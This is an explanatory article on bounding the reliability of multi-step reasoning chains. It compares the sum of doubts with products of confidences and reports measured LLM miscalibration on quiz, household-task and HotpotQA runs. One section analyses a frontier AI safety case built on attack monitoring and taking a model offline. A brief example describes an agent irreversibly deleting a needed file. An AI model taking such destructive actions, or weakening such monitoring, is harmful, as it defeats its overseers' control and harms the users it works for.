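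However, a case that is harder at one step may be easier at another. Suppose half the contracts are long with simple sums, and the rest are short with complicated sums. A model misreads 10 percent of the long contracts and gets 10 percent of the complicated sums wrong, but makes no other mistakes. Each step is right 95 percent of the time overall. Both steps are right in 90 percent of the contracts, slightly less than the 90.25 percent that multiplying the two rates would give.

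Logic alone can also prevent two premises from both being false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an argument with the premises "p or q" and "if p, then q", and the conclusion q. The first premise is false only when p and q are both false. The second, as logicians usually read "if", is false only when p is true and q is false. The premises can't both be false, so the sum-of-doubts bound is always exact for this argument. If the premises have probabilities of 6/7 and 5/7, the conclusion has a probability of 4/7, or about 0.57, while the product of the premises' probabilities is about 0.61.

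The choice of test data can have the same effect. Suppose researchers build a test set of ten-step solutions by planting one error at a random step in each. Each step is right in 90 percent of the solutions, so multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.35, but no solution is free of errors.

#### Evidence for positive dependence

The owner can test the condition directly by grading complete chains and comparing each step's success rate after a correct prefix with its overall success rate. Testing pairs of steps is not enough. In the first section's example with two fair coins, step 3 was right when the coins matched. If it is right when they differ, every pair of steps is still independent, but the three steps can never all be right, even though the product of their marginal probabilities is 1/8.

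Published measurements are scarce. Lin and colleagues tested two models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Both models were more likely to succeed at a step when all the earlier steps had succeeded, and beyond the first few steps the marginal product underestimated the true reliability. When the researchers chained separate questions together, they found only weak evidence of positive dependence, and in just one of four conditions. The owner can't assume that contract analysis resembles household tasks, so she needs graded chains of her own before she relies on 0.60.

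### How confident each step must be

Both rules can also run backward, from the reliability the owner wants to the confidence that each step needs. For a chain of T equally reliable steps, the sum of doubts requires a confidence of 1 − (1 − R)/T per step, while the product requires the Tth root of R:

| Required chain reliability | Steps | Per step, by sum of doubts | Per step, by product |
|---|---|---|---|
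| 0.60 | 10 | 0.9600 | 0.9502 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.9950 | 0.9949 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.9975 | 0.9974 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.9990 | 0.9990 |

To keep confidence in a ten-step chain at 0.95, the doubt per step can be at most 0.0050, or 0.0051 if errors are assumed to be independent. The limits are close because they differ only on account of chains with more than one error, which are rare when every step is reliable. With steps at 0.995, 10,000 ten-step chains contain about 500 errors. If the errors are independent, they fall in about 489 different chains, so adding up the doubts overstates the number of flawed chains by only about 11.

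Strong clustering would make a much larger difference. If all the errors fell in the same chains, 0.95 per step would be enough for a chain reliability of 0.95. But the owner would need evidence of that clustering.

It takes a lot of grading to show that steps are right 99.5 percent of the time. Suppose a grader checks one random step from each of 598 ten-step chains and finds no errors. She can then conclude at the 95 percent level that the average doubt is at most 0.005, which by the bound makes chain reliability at least 0.95. If she instead grades every step of 59 chains and finds no errors, she can reach the same conclusion about chain reliability without the bound, after grading 590 steps. The bound is most useful when she can't get whole chains graded, for example because a different specialist has to vouch for each step.

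#### A cyber-misuse safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both rules to a real argument structure. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. They took a fragment of a published template for an AI model that someone might misuse for cyberattacks. Its main claim is that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This rests on three claims:

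- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false.

Another four inputs are confidences that the evidence and reasoning support these claims, so the fragment has seven inputs. For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave the three claims confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, which alone would give a product of 0.43 and a sum-of-doubts bound of 0.30. With all seven inputs, the product fell to 0.2 and the bound fell below zero.

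They then calculated the values the seven inputs would need for 95 percent overall confidence. If all seven are equal, each has to be 0.99286 by the sum of doubts or 0.99270 by the product. They judged this extremely difficult to achieve for any of the claims, given the many social and technical factors involved and the gaps in researchers' understanding of frontier AI systems. A complete safety case is much larger than this fragment. With 70 equal inputs, the sum of doubts would require about 0.9993 for each.

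The paper wrongly states that the sum-of-doubts bound, like the product, assumes independent claims. The bound holds without that assumption, and it is exact when no two claims can fail together. A developer who can't defend independence can therefore still use the sum of doubts, which in this example gives a result only 0.00016 per input lower than the product.

Barrett and colleagues also note that both rules penalize thorough arguments, because every added claim with any doubt lowers the total. Assurance 2.0, the method they used, lets analysts raise the result by hand to compensate, but the raised figure is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. If splitting a claim into smaller ones has strengthened the argument, the analyst can show this by justifying a smaller doubt for each part.

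### Allowing for miscalibration

Every bound in this section assumes that the steps are right at least as often as their confidences imply. If the owner's model states 0.95 for each of ten steps but is right only 90 percent of the time, the true error probabilities add up to 1, and the lower bound on the chance that all ten are right is 0 instead of 0.50.

She can correct for this by adding an allowance a_t to each doubt. The allowance is an upper limit on the model's overconfidence at that step, meaning its confidence minus its accuracy:

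R ≥ 1 − Σ (1 − c_t + a_t).

An allowance of 0.02 per step raises each doubt from 0.05 to 0.07 and lowers the bound from 0.50 to 0.30. If she has shown positive dependence, she can multiply the reduced confidences instead, which gives 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48.

Small calibration errors matter most when the required confidence is high. If the stated confidence is 0.995 per step but the true probability is 0.985, the chance of error at each step triples from 0.005 to 0.015, and the ten-step lower bound falls from 0.95 to 0.85. This overconfidence of 0.01 is about 100 times the amount by which assuming independence changed the required confidence per step.

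The allowance also has to cover sampling error. Suppose she grades 1,000 steps from different chains, all with a stated confidence of 0.95, and 930 are right. The measured overconfidence is 0.02, but the one-sided 95 percent lower limit on the accuracy is about 0.915. The allowance should therefore be 0.035, which reduces the bound to 0.15. If she measures accuracy separately at each of the ten positions, any of the ten limits could be wrong. She can be 95 percent sure of all ten, by Boole's inequality, if she computes each limit at the 99.5 percent level.

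An overall ECE averages over all confidences, so it is not a safe allowance for the error at any one of them. If the model gives 0.95 to only a fifth of its steps, its ECE can be 0.01 even when it is overconfident by 0.05 on those steps, which is enough to lower the ten-step bound to zero.

If confidences are calibrated only step by step, the average sum-of-doubts bound over all chains can't exceed average chain reliability, provided the average includes negative bounds. Applying the bound to a particular group, such as chains with ten values of 0.95, requires knowing that steps in those chains are right at least 95 percent of the time. This is less demanding than the condition for a calibrated confidence product, which requires knowing how often each step is right after a correct prefix.

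The bound can also reveal miscalibration. If she grades many chains with ten values of 0.95 and only 40 percent are free of errors, no pattern of dependence can explain the result. The true doubts must add up to at least 0.60, so the model is overconfident by an average of at least 0.01 per step. With positive dependence, any reliability below 0.60 is a sign of overconfidence. Lin and colleagues likewise note that positive dependence can't cause a product to greatly overestimate reliability, so when one does, the stated confidences need checking.

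## From correct steps to a true conclusion

The bounds so far are on chain reliability, but the owner asked whether the conclusion is true. A chain can reach a true conclusion despite a wrong step, or a false one even when all ten steps are right.

### What entailment guarantees

Steps entail a conclusion if the conclusion can't be false when all the steps are true. Every case with ten true steps is then also a case with a true conclusion, so conclusion reliability is at least as high as chain reliability R. The law of total probability adds the cases that this leaves out:

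P(conclusion true) = R × P(true | every step right) + (1 − R) × P(true | some step wrong).

With entailment, the first conditional probability is 1. If u stands for the second,

conclusion reliability = R + (1 − R) × u.

Suppose the chain reliability is 0.599 and 30 percent of flawed chains still end in a true conclusion. The probability that the conclusion is true is then 0.599 + 0.401 × 0.30 = 0.72. Out of 1,000 such chains, 599 have no error, and about 120 of the other 401 still end in a true conclusion.

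The value of u depends on the kind of question. On a yes-or-no question, a flawed chain might be right half the time, which makes the conclusion's probability 0.80. If the answer is a six-digit number, a flawed chain will rarely reach it by luck, and the probability stays near 0.60. The owner can estimate u by grading chains that contain a wrong step and counting how many end in a true conclusion. If she has only the sum-of-doubts bound of 0.50 for the chain, she can use it in place of R. If u is at least 0.30, the conclusion's probability is then at least 0.65.

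A conclusion can be more probable than this minimum, and even more probable than its least probable premise. For example, "it rained last night" and "if it rained, the lawn is wet" entail that the lawn is wet. If the probability of rain is 0.30 but the owner runs a sprinkler most nights, the probability that the lawn is wet may be 0.95. People easily mistake the minimum for a maximum. In *Deductive Arguments and Probability* (2016), the philosopher William Lane Craig answers a reader who thought the probability of the least probable premise was an upper limit.

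Craig had long held that a valid argument is good if each premise is more probable than not. The philosopher Timothy McGrew persuaded him that this isn't enough. If three independent premises each have a probability of 0.51, the probability that all three are true is about 0.13. To guarantee that everything the premises entail is more probable than not, the probability that they are all true must be above 0.5, because the premises also entail that they are all true.

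### Hidden premises and invalid inferences

If the steps don't entail the conclusion, it can be false even when every step is right. Let v be the probability that it is true in that case. Then

conclusion reliability = R × v + (1 − R) × u.

Suppose the owner's ten steps work out what a contract says about late delivery, and the conclusion is that the supplier owes her a penalty. The conclusion also depends on an assumption that none of the steps mentions, which is that no later amendment removed the penalty clause. If that assumption holds 70 percent of the time when the steps are right, then v is 0.70. With u still at 0.30, the conclusion's probability is 0.599 × 0.70 + 0.401 × 0.30 = 0.54, so the product of 0.60 is now too high. If she knows nothing about v and u, the conclusion could have any probability from 0 to 1, whatever the product is.

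A small gap in the argument, such as a hidden premise, may leave the bound intact, because some flawed chains still reach true conclusions. With R at 0.599 and u at 0.30, the product stays at or below the true probability as long as v is at least 0.80. If R is 0.95 and u is unchanged, v has to be at least 0.984, because fewer chains are flawed and so fewer reach a true conclusion by luck. A hidden premise is therefore more likely to break the bound when the chain looks more reliable.

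The owner can fix this by adding the missing assumption as an eleventh step. If it has a probability of 0.70 given that the first ten steps are right, the conclusion's probability is at least 0.599 × 0.70 = 0.42. The new step also adds 0.30 to the sum of doubts, which lowers that bound from 0.50 to 0.20. If she can't name the assumption, she can ask the model for v directly: "If all ten steps are true, how likely is the conclusion?" A model that has overlooked the assumption will probably give too high a number, so she should first ask it how the conclusion could be false even if every step is true.

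If "right" means "true" and the conclusion is the last step, the product of the step confidences needs no extra factor. The confidence in the last step, given that the others are right, already accounts for the chance that the conclusion is false although the earlier steps are true. If "right" means only that a step follows from what comes before, the product also needs a factor for the probability that the starting information is true, because every step can follow correctly from a false figure.

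Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, attach such a factor to the steps of a safety argument. Assurance 2.0 is the method that Barrett and colleagues applied to the cyber-misuse safety case. Its "sideclaim" states the conditions under which a step is sound. For example, tests that exercise all of a program's code can support the claim that the program contains no unreachable code, but only if the testers measured coverage on the code that actually runs. If confidence is 0.80 in the test result, 0.90 in the sideclaim and 0.95 in the inference, confidence in the claim is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.684.

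### The dispute over dwindling probabilities

A long-running dispute in the philosophy of religion turns on what a product of step probabilities can show. In 2000, the Christian philosopher Alvin Plantinga used one to argue that historical evidence alone can't support firm belief in Christianity, which he thinks has another source. His calculation is in *Why Necessary?*, a section of his book *Warranted Christian Belief*. He gave each claim a probability on the assumption that the ones above it are true:

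| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| God exists | At least 0.9 |
| God would make some revelation to humankind | 0.9 to 1 |
| Jesus's teachings can be sensibly extended to the central Christian claims | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| By raising him, God endorsed his teachings | 0.9 |
| The extension of those teachings is true | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The low ends multiply to 0.21, and Plantinga gets 0.35 from the midpoints. He called this decline the principle of dwindling probabilities. He held that a historian who has argued for an intermediate claim must carry its uncertainty forward instead of treating the claim as known.

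These are conditional probabilities, so Plantinga avoided the main error of the multiple stage fallacy. He also wrote that the result was "at least" 0.35. He illustrated this with a party. Paul will attend with a probability of 0.9, and if he does, Eleonore will attend with a probability of 0.9, so the probability that she attends is at least 0.81. A footnote adds the missing term for her coming without him. If she has a 0.30 probability of coming when Paul doesn't, the total is 0.84.

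Even so, Plantinga (2001), in *Rationality and public evidence*, concludes that the evidence is weak, stating that such arguments show at most that Christian belief is "not wholly improbable". With these numbers, this line of argument gives a lower bound of 0.35, which fails to establish that the belief is likely but doesn't show that it is unlikely on the same evidence.

#### Other routes and high step probabilities

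The philosopher Richard Swinburne, whose work Plantinga had used as his model, replied in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, taken from a 2004 paper. He objected that Plantinga had acknowledged the other routes to the conclusion but ignored them. For instance, God might have endorsed the church's teaching without endorsing Jesus's earlier teaching. The probability of the conclusion is the sum over all routes, whereas the product covers only the cases where every claim in the table is true.

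Swinburne also pointed out that the probability of a long chain need not fall much. Suppose 90 widgets drawn at random from a batch of 100 are all red. He puts the probability that the other ten are also red at about 0.9. This is a ten-step chain whose conditional probabilities must average about 0.99. The same result follows if every number of red widgets from 0 to 100 was equally likely beforehand. The ten conditional probabilities are then 91/92, 92/93, and so on to 100/101, and their product is 91/101, or about 0.90.

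Craig argues from an astronomical example that something must be wrong with Plantinga's principle. The case that Cygnus X-1 is a black hole rests on six hypotheses. If each had a probability of 0.9, their product would be 0.53, yet most astronomers consider the conclusion very probable. The example doesn't count against multiplication, because if astronomers are right to be confident, either some of the six probabilities are well above 0.9 or other arguments also support the conclusion.

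#### Evidence that arrives along the way

Timothy McGrew's *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004) started the exchange that exposed a more serious problem. According to Craig, McGrew objected that Plantinga held the evidence constant while adding claims to the hypothesis, whereas historians bring in new evidence with each new claim, and this evidence can also support the earlier claims.

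The owner could make the same mistake with a contract. Suppose there is a 0.60 chance that her supplier received a notice of new terms, and a 0.50 chance that it agreed to them if it did. It can't have agreed without receiving them, so agreement has a probability of 0.30. She then finds an email that seems to accept the terms. Such an email would exist with a probability of 0.90 if the supplier had agreed and 0.01 if it hadn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of agreement is now

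(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.97.

This is far above the 0.60 she first gave to receipt alone, because the email is also evidence that the notice arrived. The probability of receipt is now 0.99, and so is the probability of agreement given receipt. If she updated only the second probability and multiplied it by the old 0.60, she would get 0.59.

Lydia McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, describes Plantinga's error as confusing a prior probability with a posterior one. On any fixed body of evidence, a claim is at least as probable as a longer claim that entails it. But new evidence can make the longer claim more probable than the shorter one was on the old evidence. Swinburne accepts both points. In a later book, he starts with a probability of 0.5 for God's existence on general evidence, then argues that adding the historical evidence raises the probability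 of God's existence, the incarnation and the resurrection together above 0.5.

It is unclear how much Plantinga conceded. He responded in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities* (2006), and Timothy and Lydia McGrew answered in *On the historical argument* (2006). According to Craig, Plantinga agreed with Timothy McGrew's analysis and said that he had objected only to the way Swinburne first formulated his case. But Lydia McGrew wrote in *Pure philosophy of religion* (2010) that in the latest exchange Plantinga was still using an agnostic's prior of about 0.5 for God's existence as an upper bound on the probability of the resurrection.

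Thomas Crisp revived the objection in 2009 without the confusion. As Lydia McGrew reports his argument, the historical evidence bears only weakly on whether any god exists. If the evidence is twice as likely with a god as without one, it raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.67, and the resurrection can't be more probable than that. She replies that the evidence would be extraordinarily improbable without a god, so the ratio could be large even though nobody can say how likely the evidence is with one. A ratio of 100 to 1 would raise 0.5 to 0.99. Both sides can accept the same probability theory and still disagree about how strongly evidence introduced late in the argument supports its first claim, that a god exists.

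Portugal (2012), in *Plantinga and the Bayesian Justification of Beliefs*, tries to show that the probability of the central Christian claims rises with each intermediate claim instead of dwindling. An imagined skeptic starts with a probability of 0.1 for the central claims. It becomes 0.45 given that God exists, 0.81 given also that God would make a revelation, and 0.91 given also that Jesus's teachings support the claims. But the skeptic hasn't learned any of these three things, and Plantinga warned against treating uncertain intermediate claims as known. Portugal's numbers give a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08 that all three are true, and without new evidence the skeptic's probability for Christianity stays at 0.1.

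If the model read the whole contract before step 1 and found nothing new later, it had the same evidence at every step of the chain, and the product of its confidences needs no correction for new information. If it searched for documents along the way, its early confidences are out of date and need revising before anyone multiplies them.

### Choosing a formula that fits the support

Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed both the product and the sum of doubts for Assurance 2.0, but in December 2025 they stopped recommending either for general use. They found that these rules give very low confidence at the top of a large argument and almost ignore how its claims support one another. A logical check only requires all the supporting claims to be true, but a probability also depends on whether three claims, for example, deal with different circumstances or give three separate reasons to believe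 the same thing.

They therefore use a different formula for each kind of support. The table applies them to three claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, along with the two older rules:

| How the claims support the conclusion | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | 1 − sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All necessary, independent | Product of confidences | 0.61 |
| Cumulative: each builds on the ones before | Product of conditional confidences (0.90, 0.89, 0.95) | 0.76 |
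| Partitioned: each covers separate circumstances | Average weighted by risk (weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.865 |
| Contained: one covers everything the others do | Highest confidence | 0.90 |
| Diverse: independent reasons for the same claim | 1 − product of doubts | 0.997 |

#### Diverse support

In their worked example, engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives them a confidence of 0.95, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 0.90. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and confidence rises to 0.995.

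Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by their confidence in the sideclaim that the methods are diverse and independent. If that confidence is 0.90, the product is just under 0.90, which is lower than the 0.95 from testing alone. This is too low if the sideclaim's failure would only mean that the methods share their blind spots. Testing would still provide 0.95, and the law of total probability gives 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 ≈ 0.99.

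A bigger weakness of the formula is that it ignores what the engineers believed beforehand. It is sound if 0.90 is the chance that static analysis settles whether the claim is true. If 0.90 is instead the probability of the claim after the analysis, the answer also depends on the claim's probability before it. Suppose the two results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. If the claim started at 0.50, Bayes' rule combines 0.95 and 0.90 into 0.994, close to the formula's answer. But if it started at 0.90, the static analysis changed nothing, and the combined probability is 0.95.

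The formula is safest for separate valid arguments, because their shared conclusion is true whenever at least one argument has only true steps. If the owner has two ten-step arguments for the same conclusion, each with a reliability of 0.599 and independent errors, the conclusion has a probability of at least 1 − 0.401² = 0.84. Two arguments from the same model may well share errors. Suppose the model makes an error in both arguments on 30 percent of questions, and errors are independent on the rest. If each argument still has a reliability of 0.599 overall, the chance that at least one has only true steps falls to 0.69.

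#### Partitioned, contained and cumulative support

Each part of a partitioned argument covers different circumstances. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60 percent of the risk comes from one hazard, 30 percent from another and 10 percent from everything else. With confidences of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80 in the three parts, the weighted average is 0.905. Multiplying this by 0.99, the confidence in the sideclaim that the parts don't overlap and leave nothing out, lowers it to 0.896.

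This is the law of total probability again, and it is correct if exactly one of the three circumstances will occur. It doesn't give the probability that the system would survive all three. That claim requires all three parts to be true, so if the confidences are independent, they multiply to 0.684.

The NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway have criticized averages of this kind. Two claims at 0.95 and 0.50 average 0.725, but splitting the stronger one into ten claims at 0.95 raises the average to 0.909. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived. Weighting the claims by risk also avoids the problem, because the average stays at 0.725 if the ten claims share the original claim's weight. In another of Graydon and Holloway's examples, 19 strong claims hide a very weak one. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after an argument has passed a logical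 check, which would have rejected the weak claim. A chain of reasoning taken directly from a language model has not passed such a check.

When two reasons may overlap completely, the cautious choice is to assume contained support, where the second reason adds nothing and confidence stays at the higher of the two figures. Two reasons at 0.49 each give a combined confidence of 0.74 if they are independent, but anything from 0.49 (full overlap) to 0.98 (no overlap) if the overlap is unknown.

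For cumulative support, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply again, this time using conditional probabilities. Their example is the cyber-misuse case from the previous section, with confidences of 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56 for its three claims. The later claims are worded to assume that the earlier stages succeeded, so the product of 0.22 is exact. The owner's ten steps are also cumulative support if her conclusion needs all of them. The new method is no reason for her to replace the chain rule with an average.

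### Backtracking and self-correction

A person or model that can revisit earlier steps may notice a mistake and correct it, as when the solver of the apple problem redoes the wrong multiplication. By the definition of chain reliability, one wrong step makes the whole chain count as wrong. But that step makes the conclusion wrong only if it is left uncorrected and the conclusion depends on it.

A simple model shows how much recovery can matter. Call a solution on track if it contains no uncorrected error. At each step, a solution that is on track goes off with a probability of 0.05, and one that is off track recovers with a probability of r. If x_t is the probability of being on track after step t, then

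x_t = 0.95 × x_{t−1} + r × (1 − x_{t−1}), with x_0 = 1.

| Chance of recovery per step | On track after 10 steps | On track after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The probability falls toward zero as the chain grows, unless recovery is possible, in which case it levels off at r / (r + 0.05). Chain reliability after ten steps is 0.599 in every row, so the whole improvement comes from the missing term. If r is 0.20 and the conclusion is true only when the solution ends on track, u is 0.53.

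The chance of recovery also depends on where the error occurs. A solver who makes an error at step 2 of 10 has eight more steps in which to notice it, which at r = 0.20 gives a 0.83 chance of recovering. Because an error at step 10 leaves no later steps in which to notice it, a final check of the last few steps is especially useful.

Rechecking can also do damage, because a solver may replace a correct step with a wrong one. Suppose rechecking raises the chance of recovery from 0 to 0.20 but also raises the chance of going off track from 0.05 to 0.15. After ten steps, the probability of being on track is 0.58, slightly worse than the 0.60 without rechecking. After 100 steps, it is 0.57, compared with 0.006 without rechecking.

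The lower bound still holds when a solution recovers from errors. If every step is right and the steps entail the conclusion, the conclusion is true, and a mistaken correction counts as a wrong step. But in a long solution with many false starts, the bound can be close to zero even though the answer is almost certainly true.

The owner can get a more useful figure by leaving out the steps that the model abandoned. Suppose a solution contains ten steps that its conclusion rests on, each at 0.95, and three abandoned attempts that the model now rates at 0.10 each. Multiplying all 13 gives 0.0006. Multiplying only the ten gives 0.60, which is the relevant product if those steps entail the conclusion. She should ask for their confidences after the solution is finished, since a step that relied on an abandoned attempt may have lost its support. Backtracking may also mean that the problem is hard,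 which is a reason for more doubt about the remaining steps.

Some mistakes can't be undone. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file at step 4 can't restore it at step 7, even if it recognizes the error. If the task needs that file, that one wrong step makes the whole run fail.

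## How the product performs on recorded model runs

Lin and colleagues compared products of step probabilities with the outcomes of recorded runs by four models on three tasks. The product was about twice the true reliability on one task and too low on another. These findings don't conflict, because they concern different products of probabilities.

### Four unrelated questions

In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, answered chains of four unrelated questions from either GSM8K or TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset. The four questions either shared one context or each had its own. This gave four conditions, with 150 chains in each. A chain was right only if all four answers were right.

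| Condition | Step accuracy | Step ECE | Chains right | Chain ECE of the product | Chain ECE of a fitted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, shared context | 0.782 | 0.175 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.145 |
| GSM8K, separate contexts | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.380 | 0.528 | 0.039 |
| TriviaQA, shared context | 0.740 | 0.159 | 0.293 | 0.361 | 0.132 |
| TriviaQA, separate contexts | 0.730 | 0.203 | 0.287 | 0.466 | 0.175 |

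Multiplying the stated confidences made the calibration error two to three times as large. In the first row, the model's average confidence was about 0.96, but only 78 percent of its answers were right. Over four steps, a confidence of 0.96 multiplies to about 0.85, while an accuracy of 0.78 multiplies to about 0.37.

The fitted forecast in the last column is a logistic regression on five summaries of the stated confidences, such as their mean and minimum. It removed most of the error without modeling dependence between the steps, so the main problem was that the confidences were too high, not that the steps depended on each other.

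The first row is also the only condition where Lin and colleagues found correlated errors. In that condition, the average confidence product was 0.840, the marginal product was 0.372, and the true chain reliability was 0.420. Overconfidence put the confidence product 0.468 above the marginal product. Positive dependence put the true reliability 0.048 above the marginal product, so the confidence product overestimated the true reliability by 0.468 − 0.048 = 0.420. The paper's main text describes the 0.048 as part of the overestimate, but according to the paper's own formula, dependence reduced the overestimate.

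The sum-of-doubts bound would have failed here too. The confidences were inflated, so four doubts of about 0.04 give a supposed lower bound of about 0.83, twice the true figure.

The evidence that errors depend on one another is weak. The average correlation between errors was 0.089, with a 95 percent interval from 0.023 to 0.159, and Lin and colleagues did not correct for having tested four conditions. Errors also had little opportunity to spread, because no question used the answer to an earlier one.

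### Household tasks

Errors can spread in ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, because each action changes what the model can do next. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 runs of up to 50 steps each across 134 games and completed the task in 51 percent of the runs. A step counted as right if it didn't increase the number of steps remaining to the goal, as calculated by the simulator's built-in planner.

| Steps | Marginal product | Observed chain reliability | Difference | Largest difference Proposition 2 allows |
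|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.490 | 0.622 | 0.132 | 0.233 |
| 50 | 0.139 | 0.274 | 0.135 | 0.757 |

At 50 steps, the true reliability was about twice the marginal product. These figures measure the chance that a run never moves away from the goal, not the chance that it completes the task. The label counts a wasted step as correct, so a run can make no errors and still run out of time.

Some of the dependence comes from the games, since a hard game makes every step more likely to be wrong. Lin and colleagues could measure this effect separately because the model played each game about four times. Across all runs, the correlation between a step being right and all earlier steps being right was 0.079. Among runs of the same game, it was 0.035, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.067. Under a stricter label, which counts a step as right only if it makes progress, the correlation within a game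 was 0.395.

A second model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave similar results with the strict label (0.265), but with the lenient label its interval included zero. The size of the dependence therefore varies greatly with what counts as a correct step. Anyone checking whether their marginal product is too low has to measure dependence with the label they plan to use.

### Why one product was too high and the other too low

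Multiplying stated confidences (the confidence product) overestimated success in the four-question chains, while multiplying observed success rates (the marginal product) underestimated it in the household tasks. Where Lin and colleagues report both products for the same chains, the marginal product was slightly too low (0.372 against an actual success rate of 0.420) and the confidence product was much too high.

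In both experiments, steps tended to succeed or fail together, so the true reliability was higher than the product of the per-step accuracies. Whether the product of the stated confidences is too high or too low depends mostly on the confidences themselves, which were too low in the household tasks. Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence was 0.225 below its accuracy over the first ten steps and 0.311 below it over the last ten. If about 96 percent of steps are right and the stated confidence is about 0.74 per step, then over ten steps the confidences multiply to about 0.05, while the accuracies multiply to 0.66.

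The owner therefore can't assume that the product errs in a particular direction. Her ten values of 0.95 could be too high, like those for the quiz questions, or too low, like those for the household tasks. To find out which, she should measure the signed gap between confidence and accuracy on graded steps before she worries about dependence between the steps.

### Overconfidence late in a run

After each step, Lin and colleagues also asked the models for the probability that the whole task would succeed. One set of runs used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. In each of up to six steps, Qwen2.5-32B could look up an article or give its final answer. It answered 66 percent of 300 questions correctly.

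| Step | Runs that reached it | Average forecast of success | Share that succeeded | Forecast minus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.490 | 0.657 | −0.166 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.634 | 0.659 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.842 | 0.680 | +0.163 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.624 | 0.345 | +0.278 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.559 | 0.276 | +0.283 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.453 | 0.133 | +0.320 |

The model started out underconfident and became overconfident. Most successful runs ended by step 3, so the runs that continued were mainly ones that were going badly. The model's forecasts fell after step 3, but much less than the success rate did.

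Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, answered the same questions in August 2026. It got 72 percent right but was overconfident at every step, by 0.245 early in its runs and by 0.608 late, though the late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. It was more accurate than the Qwen model but worse calibrated, with a TC-ECE (the calibration error over all checkpoints) of 0.248, compared with 0.125 for Qwen.

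In the household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts went from 0.117 too low in the first ten steps to 0.420 too high in the last ten. Llama's were too high throughout, by 0.301 in the first ten steps and 0.832 in the last ten. Forecasts late in a run were overconfident in all four combinations of model and task, but the direction of the early error varied. Both models were underconfident about their individual steps in these runs, so testing one kind of confidence doesn't establish the calibration of the other.

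#### The product as a running forecast

The product of the confidences stated so far can also serve as a forecast. After one step it includes only that step's confidence, so it starts high and falls as the run goes on. The table compares the product with the model's own forecast and with a baseline that uses only the step number.

| Run | TC-ECE: product | TC-ECE: stated forecast | TC-ECE: step number | AUROC: product | AUROC: stated forecast | AUROC: step number |
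|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.084 | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.630 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.193 | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.732 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.093 | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.662 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The product had a lower calibration error than the model's own forecast in all three runs and separated successes from failures better. But its AUROC was higher than the step number's only on HotpotQA. Its good AUROC in the household tasks may come largely from falling a little at every step, so that it tracks how long the run has gone on, which the step number shows without any input from the model. Gemini's runs on HotpotQA were so short that the step number was no better than guessing. Both the product and Gemini's own forecast ranked these runs better, but their calibration errors were more than 0.2 higher than the baseline's.

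Llama's own forecast ranked runs worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.293. Failed runs tended to have higher forecasts than successful ones. Recalibration reduced the calibration error to almost zero, but only by moving every forecast close to the average success rate.

#### Recovery after the first error

The household runs also provide a rough measurement of u, the probability that a run with a wrong step still succeeds. Qwen3.5-9B made its first error about a third of the way through a run, with an average confidence of 0.86 in that step. The remaining plan returned to its earlier length in 60 percent of these runs, so the model often undid the damage, but only 10 percent of them completed the task. For Llama, the figures were 63 and 8 percent.

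Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps spent on repairs, which left too few to finish. That is plausible with a limit of 50 steps, but hard games produce more errors and more failures, so the errors may not have caused all the failures. A chain of reasoning about a contract has no such limit unless the owner sets one, so her u could be much higher.

### The argument that errors compound exponentially

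Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same multiplication in talks in 2023 to argue that language models can't be made reliable as long as they write one token after another. If each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37 percent of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1 percent of the time.

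The formula is the chain rule with the same conditional probability at every step. The arithmetic is sound if e is the chance of a fatal error given that none has happened yet, so the dispute is about e. A wrong product in line 1 of the apple problem doesn't rule out a correct answer if the solver can still write "that should be 60". For a model that checks its work, e must therefore count only the errors it never repairs, which may be a small share of all its errors. There is also no reason for e to be the same for every token, since most tokens in a solution are easy to get right and a few decide the outcome.

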